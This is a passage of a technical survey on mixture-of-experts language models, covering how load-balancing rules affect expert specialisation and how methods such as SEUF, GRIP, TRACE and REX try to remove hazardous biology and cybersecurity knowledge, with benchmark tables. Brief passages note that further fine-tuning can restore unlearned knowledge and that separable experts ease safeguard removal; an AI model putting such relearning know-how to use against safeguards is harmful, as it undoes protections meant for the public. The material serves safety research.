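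Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) point out in *MoE Routing Testbed* that keeping every expert learning takes less balance than keeping every processor busy. An expert keeps learning if it receives enough tokens over the course of training, whereas processors stay fully busy only if the experts receive equal numbers of tokens at every step. Developers mostly used one rule for both purposes and set it to meet the stricter requirement.

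### The balancing loss

The usual rule adds a penalty to the training objective:

L = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ, with i running over the N experts in a layer.

Here fᵢ is expert i's share of the router's selections in a batch, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives expert i across that batch's tokens. The probabilities come from a softmax over all N scores. Developers multiply L by a small weight, such as 0.01, and add the result to the ordinary loss for predicting text.

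Training lowers L by adjusting Pᵢ rather than fᵢ, because a count of selections changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The derivative of L with respect to Pᵢ is N fᵢ, so training pushes down hardest on the probabilities of the experts that the router uses most. If all experts get equal use, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/N and L is 1.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs one per token, and the router is nearly certain of its choices, so Pᵢ is about equal to fᵢ. A small batch of code uses only experts 1 and 2, equally, so L = 4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2. A second batch of the same size contains prose and uses only experts 3 and 4, equally, so its loss is also 2. If the developer averages the losses of the separate batches, the penalty is 2, and training will push the router to spread code over all four experts.

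Global balancing calculates the loss once over both batches together. Each expert then has a quarter of the selections, so L = 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1, the same as for even use. The router's choices are the same as before, but global balancing does not penalise the specialisation that local balancing penalises.

Specialisation adds no balancing penalty here only because there is as much code as prose. If prose made up three quarters of the text, the shares would be ⅛, ⅛, ⅜ and ⅜, and L would be 1.25. Training would then push the router to send some prose to the code experts. Global balancing lets experts specialise by subject when each subject's share of the experts roughly matches its share of the text.

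### From local to global balancing

In a large training run, each processor handles a small part of the batch at a time, called a micro-batch. A micro-batch may hold only a few sequences of text, and developers often fill it from a single domain to control the mix of data. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2025) found that most open-source training frameworks calculated the balancing loss within each micro-batch and then averaged it, which is a form of local balancing.

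Their remedy is to add up selection counts across processors before calculating the loss. The processors need to exchange only one number per expert, rather than a record of where every token went. If there are too few processors to hold the whole batch at once, a running total over successive micro-batches gives nearly the same result.

Qiu and colleagues compared the two versions on models of three sizes, using tests that included MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

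| Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced over | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion / 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 41.6 | 13.6 | 8.167 |
| 3.4 billion / 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 512 | 43.5 | 15.3 | 8.038 |
| 15 billion / 2.5 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 5.778 |
| 15 billion / 2.5 billion | 400 billion | 512 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 5.603 |
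| 43 billion / 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 5.862 |
| 43 billion / 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 128 | 57.3 | 46.3 | 5.779 |

A larger batch also gives a steadier estimate of how often each expert is used, which could have explained the improvement. A control experiment tested this by calculating the selection shares from a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch. The smallest model's perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with full global balancing, so the gain came from the variety of the text. Weakening the local loss helped much less. Perplexity improved only from 8.167 to 8.154 at half the usual weight, and to 8.159 at an eighth.

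The experts also became more specialised by domain. With local balancing, the router selected most experts about equally often on English literature, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 even on code or mathematics. With global balancing, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, and few of these were among the most used for code. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of specialisation is mainly these frequencies. They did not test what knowledge the experts held or what the model would lose without them.

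This result may help explain why researchers disagree about what experts specialise in. Routing in Mixtral and OpenMoE seemed to follow individual words or syntax, and Qiu and colleagues attribute these models' lack of specialisation by domain partly to local balancing. Herbst and colleagues found Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts easier to interpret than Mixtral's and put the difference down to sparser routing. But the Qwen3 family was trained with global balancing, so the balancing rule may explain part of the difference.

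Global balancing made training the largest model 5.8% slower, at 1.64 seconds per step instead of 1.55. Communication accounted for about one percentage point, and most of the rest came from uneven work within micro-batches. Adding back a local loss at 1% of the global weight cut the slowdown to 2.6% and lowered MMLU only from 57.3 to 57.0. For the smallest model, widening the balancing from two sequences to eight improved perplexity more than running six experts per token instead of four. A developer interested only in performance for a given amount of computation would therefore have good reason to switch to global balancing.

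The effect of a load-balancing rule also depends on when in training it is applied. In a run of 100,000 steps, balancing over 512 sequences from the start gave a perplexity of 7.199, compared with 7.383 for two sequences. Switching from two to 512 after only 10,000 steps gave 7.283, losing nearly half of the benefit. Switching from 512 to two halfway through gave 7.373, losing almost all of it. Routing patterns seem to form early, and a developer cannot expect to get the full benefit by correcting the rule in a finished model.

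Several developers have adopted global balancing. *Demons in the Detail* was written mostly by members of Alibaba's Qwen team, and *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) reports that Qwen3 uses the global loss. Li reports that Qwen3-235B-A22B has no shared experts and relies on global balancing to let common abilities form among the routed ones. Li also proposes a controlled comparison between this design and one with shared experts, to show whether specialisation needs them. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) gives specialisation as one reason for that model's use of global balancing. EMO, which trains experts to form usable groups, also depends on global balancing.

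### Testing routers against a known division

It is hard to judge how well a router divides ordinary training data among experts, because nobody knows which tokens ought to share an expert. Falke and colleagues built a test in which the right division is fairly clear. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, including Korean, Hebrew and Thai. Each model's single MoE layer had 32 experts and ran four per token, so each language could have four experts of its own.

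They also built a reference router that sent the half of the tokens most characteristic of a language to that language's experts and let the model learn where to send the rest. This produced a lower loss on unseen text than any of the fully learned routers. When the reference router instead sorted every token by language, the model did worse than with learned routing, because digits, punctuation and many names occur in all eight languages. In this setting, assigning experts to separate domains improved the model as long as it could learn where to send the general tokens.

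Falke and colleagues measured specialisation by routing purity. For each expert, they took the share of its characteristic tokens that came from its most common language, then averaged over the experts. An expert that served all eight languages equally would score 0.125, and one that served a single language would score 1. They measured how evenly the router used the experts with

utilisation = Σ min(fᵢ, 1/N),

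which falls below 1 when some experts receive less than their fair share.

The study compared 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and scope (the number of sequences over which load is balanced). With a scope of one sequence, any gain in utilisation lowered purity almost proportionally. With a scope of 64, a model could have both high utilisation and high purity. The method made little difference once the scope was large.

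To save time, some training systems also limit how many tokens an expert may accept from a micro-batch, leaving the excess tokens without an expert. When Falke and colleagues added such limits, purity fell, and the best models were now those with strong local balancing, because the damage from dropping tokens outweighed the benefit of specialisation. Newer software can handle uneven loads without dropping tokens. According to Li, the most common combination of techniques in large models by 2026 includes both this software and wider balancing.

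To test the result at a larger scale, Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of ordinary training data. Widening the scope from 4 to 16 sequences, and then to 64, reduced the loss each time, especially on mathematics and scientific papers, while utilisation stayed at about 0.96. They take the lower loss as a sign of better specialisation, but they did not measure routing purity directly because it requires the labelled domains of the small test. The languages in that test are also much easier to separate than virology and ordinary biology.

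On the eight-language data, a combined score for purity and utilisation had a rank correlation of −0.80 with loss, so models with better routing tended to make better predictions. The correlation was only −0.28 when the same small models were trained on an ordinary mixture of web data. A developer who compared balancing rules in small trials on web data and looked only at the loss might therefore see no reason to prefer the rule that allowed specialisation.

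### Balancing with a bias

DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a different method. The router adds an adjustable bias bᵢ to each expert's score when it selects the top k experts, but leaves the bias out when it calculates how much weight each selected expert gets. After every training step, the developer's software updates the bias:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + η × sign(r − nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i received, r is its fair share, and η is a small constant. The update raises the bias of an underused expert and lowers that of an overused one. This update adds nothing to the loss and does not directly change the router's learned weights. Li notes that DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a very weak loss on individual sequences to prevent extreme imbalance.

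Scope also matters for the bias method. In Qiu and colleagues' smallest model, its perplexity fell from 8.521 to 8.080 when they balanced over 512 sequences instead of four. The balancing loss did slightly better at both scopes. Like Qiu and colleagues, Falke and colleagues found that the two methods perform about equally when they have the same scope, although the bias method was at first thought to be better.

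Hou and Yurtsever explain the difference between the methods in terms of feedback control. The balancing loss responds to the present imbalance, but the language-modelling objective may push the other way, and the two settle with some imbalance remaining. A bias keeps growing while an expert is underused, so it can eventually outweigh the router's low score for that expert. But the standard update changes the bias by the same amount whether the expert is slightly or severely underused. Hou and Yurtsever instead scale the update to the size of the error relative to the fair share, which balances the load more closely. The difference was largest with 64 experts, the most they tried. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) also found that, with the standard bias method, the load became much more uneven as the number of experts grew.

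They then measured how much the choice of expert reveals about the subject of the text. For this they used OLMoE-1B-7B, a finished model, and trained it further with each balancing method. They ran the resulting models on 256 passages from each of seven domains and calculated the mutual information

I = H(expert) − H(expert | domain)

for each layer. H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. I is zero if all domains use the experts in the same proportions. Its maximum is ln 7, or about 1.95, which it would reach if a single selected expert always identified the domain. The original OLMoE model scored 0.141, about 7% of the maximum. That is a long way from one expert per domain, although an observer who saw all eight selected experts in all 16 layers could learn more.

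The table gives results after further training on mixed text and, in a separate run, on code alone. Overload is the fraction by which the busiest expert's token count exceeds its fair share, so 0.34 means 34% too many.

| Balancing method | Information after mixed text | Overload on mixed text | Information after code | Overload on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.146 | 0.91 | 0.137 | 5.79 |
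| Balancing loss, weight 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.88 | 0.110 | 4.29 |
| Standard bias | 0.145 | 0.34 | 0.074 | 0.46 |
| Standard bias, set to zero after training | 0.147 | 0.87 | 0.110 | 4.14 |
| Hou and Yurtsever's bias | 0.145 | 0.07 | 0.074 | 0.11 |

On mixed text, the bias made the load much more even and removed almost no information, but it removed about half of the information when the training text was code. This is because, as in the four-expert example, global balancing has the same effect as local balancing if every sequence in the batch is code, since there is no other text to occupy the remaining experts. The bias spread code over all the experts and also made the other six domains more alike in which experts they used.

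The loss appears to preserve more information than the bias after training on code, but it left the busiest expert with more than five times its fair share of the load. When Hou and Yurtsever increased the loss's weight to even out the load, it preserved less information than the bias and still balanced less well. Another advantage of the bias is that it is partly reversible. Setting it to zero after training recovered more than half of the lost information, because much of the router's original preference remained in its weights. This also lowered perplexity on code by about 1%, but most of the overload came back.

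A user who trained an open-weight model further on a single kind of text, with strong balancing switched on, could blur a division between experts that the original developer had relied on. Hou and Yurtsever found that the models with a bias also forgot more of their earlier training. In the run on code, their MMLU accuracy was 46%, compared with 50% without balancing. Hou and Yurtsever suspect that code displaced what some experts had learned before, but did not test this. All these results come from one model family with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small for a production model.

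### Rewarding experts for being different

Developers can also add a training objective that directly favours specialisation. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, argue that a balancing loss is particularly harmful when developers fine-tune a model on a narrow task. The loss sends tokens to unsuitable experts, which then learn similar things, and this leaves the router less basis for choosing between them. They added one loss that makes the outputs of experts working on the same token less alike, and another that makes the router's scores more varied. Overlap between experts fell by up to 45%, while the load stayed about as even as before.

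*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar penalty on experts that respond alike to the same token with a loss that encourages tokens to follow consistent paths through successive layers. In pretraining, the combination reduced perplexity by up to 2.7%. Both papers support the view that experts can specialise while being used evenly, since each token can strongly prefer certain experts while the totals over many tokens stay equal.

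Losses that make experts less redundant may be of little use for removing knowledge, because they don't reward keeping a subject in one place. Two experts can meet the objective by doing different work on the same chemistry token, with one handling its grammar and the other its chemical meaning. They can also meet it by splitting the chemistry between them, which would make chemistry harder to delete.

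### Why specialisation returned

Local balancing supports the strong form of the erosion argument, that efficiency conflicts with a useful feature. A rule meant to keep processors busy suppressed specialisation, apparently without anyone intending it. The evidence suits this claim because Qiu and colleagues compared models that differed only in the scope of balancing.

However, developers later restored specialisation for the sake of efficiency, without needing to value its safety benefits. Specialised experts predict text better, and this improvement was worth more than a few per cent of training speed. Developers want both faster training and a better model for the same computation, and these goals conflicted here, whereas the erosion argument treats efficiency as a single goal.

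Developers will keep the specialisation that improves prediction, which may not be the kind that makes hazardous knowledge removable. In a layer with 128 experts, an equal share is 0.78% of selections. If virology makes up 0.01% of the training text, a dedicated virology expert would be almost idle, and even global balancing would push the router to send it other material. Broad domains such as code can fill several experts, but a small hazardous subject will normally have to share an expert with other subjects. To keep it separate, a developer would have to add something to training beyond what efficiency requires.

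## Unlearning inside the experts of a finished model

Unlearning methods train a finished model further so that it loses specified knowledge. In an MoE model, they might erase hazardous knowledge from the experts that hold it, without a new architecture or any change to pretraining. Several groups have tried this and found that the router causes a problem that dense models do not have.

### How unlearning works

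An unlearning method needs two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, such as papers on dangerous pathogens. The retain set contains other text, such as Wikipedia articles, that the model should handle as well as before. Most methods train the model on both, with a combined loss:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

The first term is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and the second is low when it still does well on the retain set. λ sets the balance between them. Gradient ascent, the crudest method, uses only the first term and trains the model to predict the forget set less accurately. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set.

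RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the model's internal states instead of its predictions. It picks one layer and a fixed random direction u, and minimises

L = ‖h(x_f) − c u‖² + α ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x_f) is the vector the layer produces for a token from the forget set, and c sets how far to push it in the random direction. The second term keeps the vectors for retain-set tokens close to h₀(x_r), the vectors the original model produced. On hazardous text, the later layers then receive a meaningless vector. The loss does not specify where the knowledge is stored or require its removal.

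The paper that introduced RMU also introduced WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A good unlearning method lowers the WMDP score to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, without lowering the MMLU score. The MMLU score matters because a model too damaged to answer any question would also score about 25% on WMDP.

### Expert selection shift

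Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, were the first to describe the problem. They applied four unlearning methods to two MoE models and two dense ones, and the MoE models mostly lost more general ability for less forgetting. RMU lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's WMDP score from 41.9% to 26.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 59.8% to 35.6%. The dense models, LLaMA3-8B and Phi-3.5, came from other developers, so architecture may not be the only reason for the difference. But Zhuang and colleagues also tracked which experts the MoE models used during unlearning, and this suggested a specific cause:

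1. At first, the router sends most of the forget set to a few experts. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, between 6 and 9 of the 64 experts in each layer processed the majority of its tokens.
2. Each training step can lower the forget loss in two ways, by changing what those experts compute or by changing which experts the router selects.
3. As the selection changes, forget-set tokens reach experts that hold little of the hazardous knowledge. Training alters these experts instead, which damages the other things they do.
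4. The original experts process fewer forget-set tokens, so they receive less of the forgetting update. An expert that processes none of these tokens receives no forgetting update at all and keeps its knowledge.

This is called expert selection shift. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *GRIP* why training so readily changes which experts are selected. The router is one small matrix that controls every expert in a layer, and they observed larger gradients for it than for the experts, so changing the router is the easier way to lower the loss.

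Zhuang and colleagues showed that a model's WMDP score can fall without any knowledge being erased from its experts. They ran gradient ascent on only the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE, leaving the experts unchanged, and its WMDP score fell to 25.3%. Its MMLU score fell to 29.8%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model seems to have lost most of its ability to answer questions on any subject.

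### Why freezing the router is not enough

Routing can still change when the routers are frozen and only the experts are trained. A router's choice depends on its input vector as well as its own weights, and that vector comes from earlier layers, whose experts are changing.

Suppose a layer has two experts and runs one per token. The router's row for expert A is (1, 0) and its row for expert B is (0, 1). A token arrives with the vector (1.0, 0.8), so A scores 1.0, B scores 0.8 and the layer runs A. Unlearning then changes an expert in an earlier layer, and the same token now arrives as (0.8, 1.0), so the layer runs B even though its own router is unchanged.

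Zhu and colleagues measured routing stability in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using RMU and WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Routing stability is the number of experts selected for a token both before and after unlearning, divided by the number selected at either time. If five of a token's eight experts stay the same, its stability is 5/11, or 0.45. Average stability on the retain set was 0.43 when unlearning could change the routers and 0.57 when the routers were frozen. Freezing the routers did not improve the MMLU score, which fell from about 70% in the original model to 32% with frozen routers and 35% without.

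### Confining the change to one expert

SEUF, the remedy that Zhuang and colleagues proposed, restricts unlearning to a single expert in the whole model. They run a sample of the forget set through the model and choose the expert with the highest average routing weight. They then train only that expert and its router, about 0.06% of the model's parameters, with any existing unlearning method. An anchor loss keeps the router sending forget-set tokens to the chosen expert:

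L_anchor = Σ (gᵢ − aᵢ)², with i running over the layer's experts.

The target aᵢ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others, so the loss grows if the routing weight gᵢ shifts to the others.

Adding SEUF to RMU raised Qwen1.5-MoE's MMLU score after unlearning from 35.6% to 53.5% and slightly lowered its WMDP score. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it raised MMLU from 45.4% to 54.2%, almost the original 55.5%, but removed less of the targeted knowledge, with a WMDP score of 28.6% instead of 25.3%.

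One expert is unlikely to hold most of a model's hazardous knowledge, since Zhou and colleagues found that a subject's neurons are spread over many experts. But changing one expert could lower the WMDP score even if the knowledge is elsewhere, because the anchor loss keeps hazardous text passing through that expert, and its disturbed output reaches every later layer. A comparison with randomly chosen experts gives mixed support to the idea that SEUF finds the right one. On Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU on a random expert left the score at 35.1%, compared with 25.4% for the expert that SEUF selected. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using a random expert lowered the score slightly more, to 27.2% compared with 28.6%, but also reduced general ability more.

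When Zhuang and colleagues used gradient ascent to reach about the same level of forgetting on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the model scored 51.0% on MMLU with one expert unlearned, 46.5% with six in the same layer, and 25.7% with six in different layers. They conclude that unlearning only one expert is best. However, gradient ascent has no retain term to protect the experts it changes, so the lower scores may reflect the method more than how many experts hold the knowledge.

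### Keeping retained text on its original route

Zhu and colleagues take the opposite view of how many experts to change. GRIP, their method, lets unlearning alter all of them but limits how the router can change. If unlearning would add a vector u to the router's row for expert j, then j's score on a token with vector x changes by the dot product u · x. GRIP adjusts u to satisfy two conditions:

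- For each retain-set token that already uses expert j, u · x = 0, so j's score stays the same.
- For each retain-set token that does not use expert j, u · x must be smaller than the gap between j's score and the lowest score among the selected experts, so j does not displace any of them.

For example, if four experts score 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0 on a token, so that the first and third run, an update may raise the second expert's score on that token by anything less than 0.5. The router can still change a lot under these conditions, because each vector has 2,048 dimensions and the retain-set tokens that use a given expert typically occupy only about 50 of them.

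Checking every retain-set token at every step would take too much computation, so GRIP enforces the conditions approximately on each batch, which makes training take 1.71 times as long. A faster version lets unlearning run without restrictions and then corrects each router once, so that its scores on the changed vectors match the original scores as closely as possible. This takes 1.21 times as long as ordinary unlearning.

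After unlearning with RMU, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 35% on MMLU without GRIP, about 65% with either version of GRIP, and 58% with SEUF. WMDP scores were between 24% and 28%. Routing stability rose to 0.96 with the version of GRIP that acts during training and 0.99 with the later correction. GRIP also helped on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. After unlearning a set of news articles with RMU, the model was tested on the articles it was meant to retain, and scored about 40 with GRIP, 14 without it, and 35 with SEUF.

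It is not clear why the version that acts during training works so well. A frozen router also satisfies both conditions, because its update is zero, yet it did far worse. Neither approach directly stops changes in earlier layers from altering the vectors that reach a router. Unlike a frozen router, GRIP lets the scores on hazardous text change. This may allow the model to reach the same forgetting score with smaller changes to its experts, but it also means that some of the apparent forgetting could still come from rerouting.

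Zhu and colleagues tested for this by running the unlearned models with the experts that the original router would have selected. With RMU alone, the WMDP score rose from 26% to 37%, so the new routing had hidden some knowledge that was still in the model. The score rose by 8 percentage points with SEUF and 3 with GRIP. This is the best evidence that GRIP removes more than the other methods, although the test can only detect knowledge accessible through the original routes.

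They also tested GRIP's two changes to SEUF separately. Replacing SEUF's anchor loss with GRIP's stricter conditions accounted for the more stable routing. With those conditions in place, changing all the experts instead of one reduced the recovered knowledge from 7 points to 3. But changing all the experts with only a soft penalty on the router lowered the MMLU score from 58% to 47%. Altering many experts seems safe only if something else keeps the model's other abilities intact.

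### Protecting the experts that change most

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, blame part of the damage on the retain set. Retain-set text protects an expert only when the router sends it there. In gradient difference, the gradient for expert j is

−p_f G_f + λ p_r G_r

where p_f and p_r are the shares of forget-set and retain-set tokens that use the expert, and G_f and G_r are the average gradients from those tokens. An expert that runs on 40% of forget-set tokens but 2% of retain-set tokens gets twenty times as much weight on forgetting as on protection, before multiplying by λ. Raising λ twentyfold would correct this for one expert but would hold back all the experts that retain-set text already uses often.

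Their method, TRACE, applies a standard outlier rule to find the experts that the forget set uses unusually often. It changes only those experts and leaves the routers fixed. It gives extra weight to retain-set tokens that pass through any of them that are poorly protected, so that protection roughly matches forgetting for each expert. In their example, this reweighting lengthened training by about 5%.

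The table compares the three methods on the smaller models. Each pair of scores gives results for the base unlearning method alone, then with the addition. The WMDP figures for TRACE average the biology and cybersecurity scores, while those for GRIP cover only cybersecurity.

| Addition | Model | Base method | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEUF | Qwen1.5-MoE | RMU | 26.1 → 25.4 | 35.6 → 53.5 |
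| GRIP, during training | Qwen1.5-MoE | RMU | 28 → 25 | 38 → 61 |
| TRACE | Qwen1.5-MoE | Gradient difference | 25.6 → 27.1 | 23.0 → 58.2 |
| SEUF | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | RMU | 25.3 → 28.6 | 45.4 → 54.2 |
| TRACE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Gradient difference | 31.3 → 26.4 | 37.2 → 55.4 |

The MMLU scores for GRIP and TRACE are not directly comparable. GRIP's 61% is higher than the roughly 60% that Zhuang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues each measured for the original Qwen1.5-MoE, so Zhu and colleagues probably ran the test differently. TRACE left both models within 1.5 points of their original MMLU scores.

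Most of TRACE's gain on these models came from choosing which experts to change. That step alone gave MMLU scores of 57.3% and 53.4%, and reweighting the retain set added only one or two points. Reweighting mattered more when Xie and colleagues made Qwen3-30B-A3B forget the *Harry Potter* books while keeping what it knew from a fan wiki. It raised the score for retained knowledge from 55.2 to 66.0. The original model scored 62.5, so the model also learned some of the wiki during unlearning.

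These results are evidence against Zhuang and colleagues' conclusion that one expert is enough. In Xie and colleagues' tests, ESFT, an older method that selects several experts in every layer, also preserved more general ability than SEUF. TRACE also suggests that fixed routers do less harm when unlearning changes only selected experts. This may be because the vectors that reach later layers change less, but that is only a guess, since Xie and colleagues' main experiments do not measure routing stability.

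### Whether the knowledge comes back

The main experiments with SEUF, GRIP and TRACE do not test whether the forgetting survives the further training that users of open-weight models routinely do. Zhuang and colleagues tried 400 automatically optimised prompts on a model unlearned with SEUF, and its score on the forgotten facts stayed at 1%. Zhu and colleagues reworded the WMDP test in two ways. This raised the score to 28% or 29% with GRIP, compared with 37% or 38% for RMU alone. A model can resist unusual prompts and still relearn quickly, because prompts do not change its parameters.

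Evidence from language models in general is discouraging. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evaluations in which further training recovered more than 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, and notes that even training on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. Jin and colleagues saw the same problem in MoE models when they compared nine unlearning methods with REX, their method of moving hazardous knowledge into added experts. One of the nine, RMU, largely preserved general ability, but most of the biology knowledge returned after ordinary fine-tuning. GRIP might do better, since it seems to leave less knowledge in the experts, but that would need testing.

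### Whether the experts helped

The comparison by Jin and colleagues also weakens the claim that methods made for dense models fail on MoE models. After RMU, all three of their models stayed within about four points of their original MMLU scores, whereas Zhuang and colleagues saw a fall of 24 points on Qwen1.5-MoE. Jin and colleagues used newer models, and they may also have trained different parameters or tuned the method differently. Changing the retain set is another simple remedy. Xie and colleagues found that gradient difference did about as well as TRACE when its retain set consisted of harmless biology and cybersecurity text, which uses many of the same experts as the forget set. So although expert selection shift is a real risk, a careful developer can probably avoid most of the damage.

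The expert structure did help to limit that damage. Changing only selected experts preserved far more general ability than changing everything, and SEUF did so by training a tiny fraction of the model. But much of this benefit consists of repairing harm that the router had caused. Zhu and colleagues compare GRIP with published results for dense models and find that it comes close to matching them. Those results come from different models than the ones GRIP was tested on, so the comparison cannot show whether experts make unlearning easier. Separately addressable parts also make it easier for anyone who holds the weights to remove a model's safeguards.

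For now, unlearning inside existing experts has much the same weakness as unlearning in a dense model. It can lower a test score to near chance without showing that the knowledge is gone. SEUF, GRIP and TRACE all leave every original expert in the released model, so further training could restore any knowledge they fail to erase.

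## REX: moving hazardous knowledge into added experts

Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory published REX (relocating into removable experts) in October 2026. The method deletes experts instead of trying to erase knowledge inside them. A developer adds a few experts to each layer of a finished MoE model, trains the model until those experts handle much of the hazardous text, and removes them before release. The developer keeps the removed experts and can put them back for authorised users.

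### Filling the added experts

REX needs a collection of hazardous text and a collection of general text. It starts by counting how often the router selects each original expert on the two collections:

Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general)

Here fᵢ is how often the router selects expert i. REX ranks experts by Δᵢ because counting hazardous tokens alone would tend to pick experts that the router selects often on all text. In every layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest Δᵢ and their router rows, then adds a little random noise to the copies. The eight originals stay in the model, but REX multiplies them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength they would compete with the copies for hazardous tokens, and at zero the model would lose too much general ability.

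The model then trains on both collections, while everything outside the routed experts and routers stays frozen, including attention and the shared experts. Both kinds of text can update the routers, but hazardous text can otherwise update only the added experts, and general text only the original ones. This restriction, called selective gradient masking, comes from SGTM, which applies it during pretraining. The training software also keeps general text out of the added experts by setting their scores to minus infinity before the router selects experts, so the original experts have to handle that text alone. Jin and colleagues expect any hazardous knowledge in the original experts to fade, because nothing in this training reinforces it.

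Two extra losses train the router to send hazardous text to the added experts and keep general text away from them. The mass loss depends on z, the average share of routing weight that the added experts receive:

- on hazardous text, λ_h max(0, 0.75 − z)
- on general text, λ_s max(0, z − 0.02)

The coefficients λ_h and λ_s are constants. The floor is 0.75 on two of the three models and 0.65 on the other. With a floor of 0.75, the loss is 0.15 λ_h if the added experts get 60% of the weight on hazardous text, and zero if they get 75% or more.

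A small average share can still hide many tokens on which an added expert has displaced an original one. The rank loss addresses this. For each general token, it is

max(0, 0.1 − (s_K − h))

where s_K is the lowest score among the original experts that the router would select and h is the highest score among the added experts. Suppose a layer runs two experts per token, and its four original experts score 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, so s_K is 1.0. An added expert with a score of 0.95 would not run, but it is within the margin of 0.1, so the loss is 0.05. At a score of 1.3 it would displace the third expert, and the loss would be 0.4. The model needs this training because the block on using added experts for general text applies only during relocation. Afterwards, the router has to keep that text away from them unaided.

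"Relocation" is a loose term for what happens in four of the six experiments. In these, Jin and colleagues set the learning rate of the added experts to zero, so hazardous text trained only the router and the added experts remained slightly noisy copies of the originals. Since copying already gives the added experts the hazardous knowledge, the difficult part is removing it from the originals.

### From excision to release

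The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Delete the added experts and their router rows, and store them.
2. Apply RMU to the remaining model, to suppress hazardous knowledge that is still there. This cleanup changes only experts in three early layers, usually layers 7 to 9.
3. Put the stored experts back into the cleaned model and fine-tune the whole of it on ordinary instructions.
4. Delete the added experts again and release what is left.

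Jin and colleagues fine-tune the complete model, even though the public will never receive it, because they expect the router to keep sending hazardous material to the added experts during fine-tuning. Anything the model relearns about that material should then end up mostly in those experts and be removed with them.

The released model has as many experts as the original, so it takes no more compute to run and needs no new software. The version for authorised users has eight more experts per layer, which increases the number of routed experts by 3% to 6%. Relocation took at most 273 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pretraining. REX therefore requires little extra work from a developer that already has an MoE model, although the developer would have to tune the scaling factor, learning rates and cleanup settings for a new model, since these differed between experiments.

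### The experiments

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The first two have 40 layers of 256 routed experts, and Gemma has 30 layers of 128. All three use eight routed experts per token. For hazardous text, they used the biology or cybersecurity collection that accompanies WMDP, and for general text, they used educational web pages. Each of the six combinations of model and subject has its own added experts.

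Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods, including RMU, gradient ascent and gradient difference. After unlearning, they fine-tuned every model in the same way on 250 million tokens of instruction data with the life-science material removed. They excluded any method that scored less than half as well as the original model on any of four general tests. In cybersecurity, this rule excluded five of the nine methods on all three models, which left four to compare with REX.

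On Qwen3.5, excision and cleanup lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. Guessing scores 25%, so REX removed 87% of the model's above-chance score (50.8 of 58.2 points). Fine-tuning then raised the score to 42.8%, so about 80% of the reduction remained. The RMU baseline lowered the score from 83.2% to 44.1%, but fine-tuning raised it to 78.3%, so only about 13% of the reduction remained.

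The version for authorised users scored 81.7% after fine-tuning, close to the 84.0% that the original model scored after the same fine-tuning. One training run had produced two models that differed by 39 points on hazardous biology and by 2 points on MMLU. None of the methods for unlearning inside existing experts produces such a pair of models from one run.

The next table shows the separate contributions of excision and cleanup, as WMDP scores in per cent. "Cleanup alone" is the same RMU recipe applied to the original model, and it differs slightly from the separately tuned RMU baseline.

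| Model and subject | Original | Excision alone | Cleanup alone | Both | Cleanup alone, then fine-tuned | Both, then fine-tuned | Both, fine-tuned with the added experts, then excised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 32.4 | 78.8 | 63.0 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 29.6 | 81.0 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 33.6 | 71.5 | 55.7 | 41.3 |
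| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6 | 43.2 | 31.8 | 28.2 | 43.5 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 58.9 | 45.1 | 30.9 | 26.3 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 50.8 | 48.1 | 30.9 | 29.4 | 37.6 | 35.7 | 34.0 |

### What excision removes and what the cleanup hides

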